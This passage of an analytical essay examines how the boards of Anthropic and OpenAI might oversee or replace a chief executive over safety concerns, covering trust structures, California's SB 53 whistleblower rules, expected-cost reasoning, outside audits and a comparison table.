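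Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, which consisted of Narasimhan and Liddell when the company filed for its IPO. Narasimhan's industry must prove to regulators that its products are safe, so he has experience judging tests run by people who want a particular result. The trustees cannot step in to make up for gaps in the committee's knowledge because, according to the filing, they have no authority over strategy or daily management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

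It is also unclear which decisions reach Anthropic's directors. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring management to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. Before the listing, the trust had a right to advance notice of certain steps, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to somebody else (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). That rule would require notice of a sale of the technology, but not of a decision to skip a test.

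### Whether staff will tell them

Staff who know that a company has skipped a promised safety test face the same risks in speaking up as whistleblowers on corporate fraud.

California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI that took effect in January 2026, protects employees of AI developers who assess or manage serious safety risks. Developers can't punish them for reporting a substantial danger to the public, or a breach of the law, to the authorities or a manager. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and share reports made through it with their officers and directors at least every quarter. An officer or director accused in a report is left out, which is the provision most useful to a board that has to check its own chief executive.

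The law also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, so some broken safety promises are offences that an authority can investigate.

SB 53 offers no reward for coming forward, though. Its protection against retaliation mainly covers safety staff, so an engineer on another team who sees a false test result has less protection. Employees at these companies also have more to lose than the whistleblowers in the fraud studies, since they may own shares worth millions of dollars that would lose value in a public scandal. But they are also richer and can find other jobs more easily, which might make them braver. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

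Anthropic's employees also vote on one of the trust's seats. This gives them a formal way to support the trust if it tries to remove a bad leader, or to defend a popular leader, as OpenAI's staff defended Altman in 2023.

### What it would cost to change leader

Before Anthropic listed its shares, Reuters reported that the company was expected to be worth about $1.5 trillion. If investors thought the chief executive accounted for 5% of that, losing him would cost shareholders $75 billion. Directors of a public company can also see within minutes, from the share price, what investors think of their decision. Nvidia's directors gave in to that kind of pressure in less than two weeks, and OpenAI's would face it too if the company lists its shares.

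A board that removes its chief executive also risks losing staff. Much of an AI developer's value lies in a few hundred researchers whom every rival wants to hire, and California law voids most agreements that would stop them from joining a rival. Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff in 2023 helped force the board to reinstate Sam Altman because the staff could all have accepted it within days.

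Anthropic may be in a slightly better position, because it has seven founders and could promote one whom the staff already trust. But the founders have voted as a group by design, and if the board dismissed the chief executive, several of them might leave with him.

### Adding harm to the public

The decision rule for an ordinary board compares the harm a chief executive might do to the company with the replacement cost. For an AI developer it needs another term:

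drop in risk × (harm to the company + weight × harm to the public) > replacement cost

The drop in risk is how much less likely the harm becomes if the board replaces the chief executive. The weight is how much the directors care about a dollar of harm to the public compared with a dollar of harm to the company. It is zero for a board that considers only shareholders and one for a board that counts the public's losses in full.

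Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He described these industry-wide figures as subjective beliefs. If one company accounts for a fifth of the 15%, or three percentage points, and replacing an untrustworthy chief executive with an honest one would cut that share by a tenth, the replacement would lower the three-year risk by 0.3 points.

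Shareholders of a company worth $1.5 trillion can lose at most $1.5 trillion, so cutting the probability of a loss by 0.3 percentage points is worth at most $4.5 billion to them. Replacing the chief executive would cost $75 billion. A board that gives no weight to harm to people other than shareholders would therefore keep the chief executive.

Christiano wrote that most people could die if developers permanently lost control of superintelligent AI. If four billion people would die, and the directors value each life at only $1 million, the loss is $4,000 trillion. Reducing its probability by 0.3 percentage points is then worth $12 trillion, or 160 times the cost of replacing the chief executive. Directors who gave the public's losses one hundredth of their full weight would still value the reduction at about $124 billion and dismiss the chief executive.

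The estimates of risk in this example are guesses, and a rule that multiplies a guess by $4,000 trillion can justify almost anything, including firing an honest chief executive on a rumour. The larger problem is that firing a chief executive may increase the risk. Suppose there is a 70% chance that it lowers the risk by 0.3 points, and a 30% chance that the staff follow their leader to a less careful company and the risk rises by 0.7 points. On average, the dismissal would then leave the risk unchanged.

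Once directors count harm to the public, the dollar cost of replacing a chief executive hardly matters. They have to judge whether the technology would be safer under a new one. OpenAI's directors faced this question in 2023, after Microsoft offered jobs to the company's staff.

Speed also matters more than usual when the board of an AI company investigates its chief executive. Christiano noted OpenAI's prediction that AI could be capable of fully automating AI research within 18 months, though he thought it could take anywhere from several months to several years. KPMG's inquiry at Wirecard took six months. An inquiry that long would use up a third of OpenAI's 18 months, so the board needs a way to limit the chief executive's authority over releases during an inquiry.

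### Which harms the law lets directors count

Public benefit status lets directors give some weight to the public's interests and protects them from investors who would have preferred more profit. Delaware law does not specify how much weight to give. Only shareholders can sue over the balance the directors strike, so the people whom an unsafe model might hurt cannot sue on that ground. At a listed company, the shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth.

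OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general go further by requiring its directors to consider only the company's mission, ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, when they make safety and security decisions. Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026) calls this the most important of 20 concessions that the officials won. In the formula, this requirement means ignoring shareholders' losses entirely.

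The rule that lets directors disregard investors' losses on safety matters may not apply to a dismissal. WilmerHale found that Altman's removal was about trust and not product safety, so the same decision today might count as an ordinary management matter, in which directors must weigh those losses. To use the safety rule, a board would have to argue that it cannot oversee safety under a chief executive it does not believe. This argument seems reasonable, but no court has considered it.

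### Outside checks

Regulators and auditors can give a board information that did not come through the chief executive, and they can act when the directors won't.

Six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, have voluntarily committed to forming internal safety teams and hiring outside auditors by December 31, 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after the auditors start, so the first auditors may begin work before anyone has decided which controls a company needs to pass.

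Illinois will require annual independent audits of large AI developers from 2028. It is the first American state to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A company can abandon a voluntary audit more easily than one required by law, but 2028 is late if Christiano's estimate for the next year is even roughly right.

Neither scheme guarantees that auditors will be willing to upset their clients, and financial auditors have often lost accounts for doing so. Auditors would be more useful to a board if the safety committee chose them, received their reports first and had sole power to dismiss them.

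After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asking him to strengthen the state's SB 53 law with independent audits and controls for shutting systems down. Its critics respond that it could adopt these measures without waiting for a law.

None of these checks can dismiss a chief executive. The attorneys general come closest because they could ask a court to enforce OpenAI's commitments, and a court order could force the Foundation's directors to use their power. Anthropic has no equivalent agreement.

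### Whether a stated purpose can hold

Anthropic argues that ordinary corporate governance is a poor fit for AI. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company describes the trust as an attempt to adapt the board to the unusual challenges and opportunities of transformative AI. Its outside lawyers, who designed the trust, made a similar argument in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), citing the founders' belief that AI might soon be immensely powerful while the companies developing it still faced few limits. OpenAI (2025) defended its own plans in a letter to California's attorney general, saying that a full account of the facts would show it was meeting its legal obligations.

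Some critics see some value in the legal terms. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped to organise the campaign against its reorganisation, counted the rule on safety decisions among the reorganisation's "silver linings". Public shareholders, who might push a company to release products faster, have no say over most of Anthropic's board and cannot outvote the founders on the rest, which gives the company's purpose a better chance of lasting.

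Others think the profit motive will eventually prevail. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a note in the Harvard Law Review, argues that profit can pull even unusually structured AI companies away from their missions. Ellen Aprill, an emerita law professor at Loyola Law School, thinks OpenAI's settlement gives stronger protection than earlier proposals did. But she told Stokel-Walker, speaking of directors who sit on both boards, that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

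The *OpenAI Report Card* adds a more specific worry about directors' own interests. It points to a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip maker in which Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, held personal stakes. It also notes that Taylor runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner. A congressional committee is investigating Altman's business dealings. No authority has found that these interests changed a board decision.

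*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay from before Anthropic's listing, argued that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust and that the company had not published the details. loops found nothing in the company's charter of September 2026 that let shareholders override the trust, but the trust's own agreement was still secret that October. The filing later that month showed that public shareholders have very little power over the trust, though the founders have some with the employees' help.

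Market pressure can also affect people whom shareholders cannot remove. OpenAI's directors answered to no investor in 2023, but they still gave way when the staff and Microsoft acted together. A trust can choose directors who care about safety, but it cannot stop researchers, customers or suppliers of computing power from leaving. Mowshowitz considers the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", which seems fair given the trustees' backgrounds. It might still do well at the narrower task of noticing a chief executive who lies.

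The third position is that nobody should expect a board to do this alone. Christiano joined OpenAI's board and still believes that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would take coordination within and between countries. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as meaning that the company would not slow development by itself and wants any slowdown to apply across the industry. If so, even a trustworthy chief executive with a diligent board would keep racing until a government stopped everyone. The board could still catch lies, a separate problem that regulators are poorly placed to notice from outside.

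### Six questions for judging such a board

The answers below describe OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026. Each question comes with the evidence that makes it worth asking.

| Question | Why it matters | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can the chief executive replace the directors? | In Eastern Europe, boards could not fire suspected self-dealers who were majority shareholders | No | No, but founders and staff can block one of the trust's choices |
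| Who chose the directors? | Boards appointed under a chief executive were slower to dismiss for poor returns | Only D'Angelo joined before Altman became chief executive | All joined under Amodei, but the trust chose half of the six |
| Who tests the safety claims? | Wirecard's board relied on management's inquiry for months | Staff, with a committee that can halt releases | Staff, with a board committee of two |
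| Can staff reach directors directly? | Organisations with a reporting channel found fraud in 11 months, against 17 | Yes, through a hotline and SB 53 | Yes, through SB 53 |
| Could the company carry on without its leader? | Nvidia's shares kept falling while it had no successor | It almost lost its staff in 2023 | Untested, though it has six other founders |
| Do those who choose the directors gain from keeping the leader? | Directors who sold shares alongside a chief executive were more lenient | Critics list outside business ties | The trustees have no financial stake |

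Anthropic does better on the last question, and OpenAI does better on the third, where its committee's authority is explicit. Neither company has shown outsiders how its board behaves when its chief executive and directors disagree about safety.

Some of that evidence would be easy to provide. OpenAI's committee could publish how many times it has required a change or delayed a release. Anthropic could publish the trust's full agreement, if it has not already done so, and fill board vacancies within a set time. Both companies could let their safety committees appoint the outside auditors who are due to start by the end of December.
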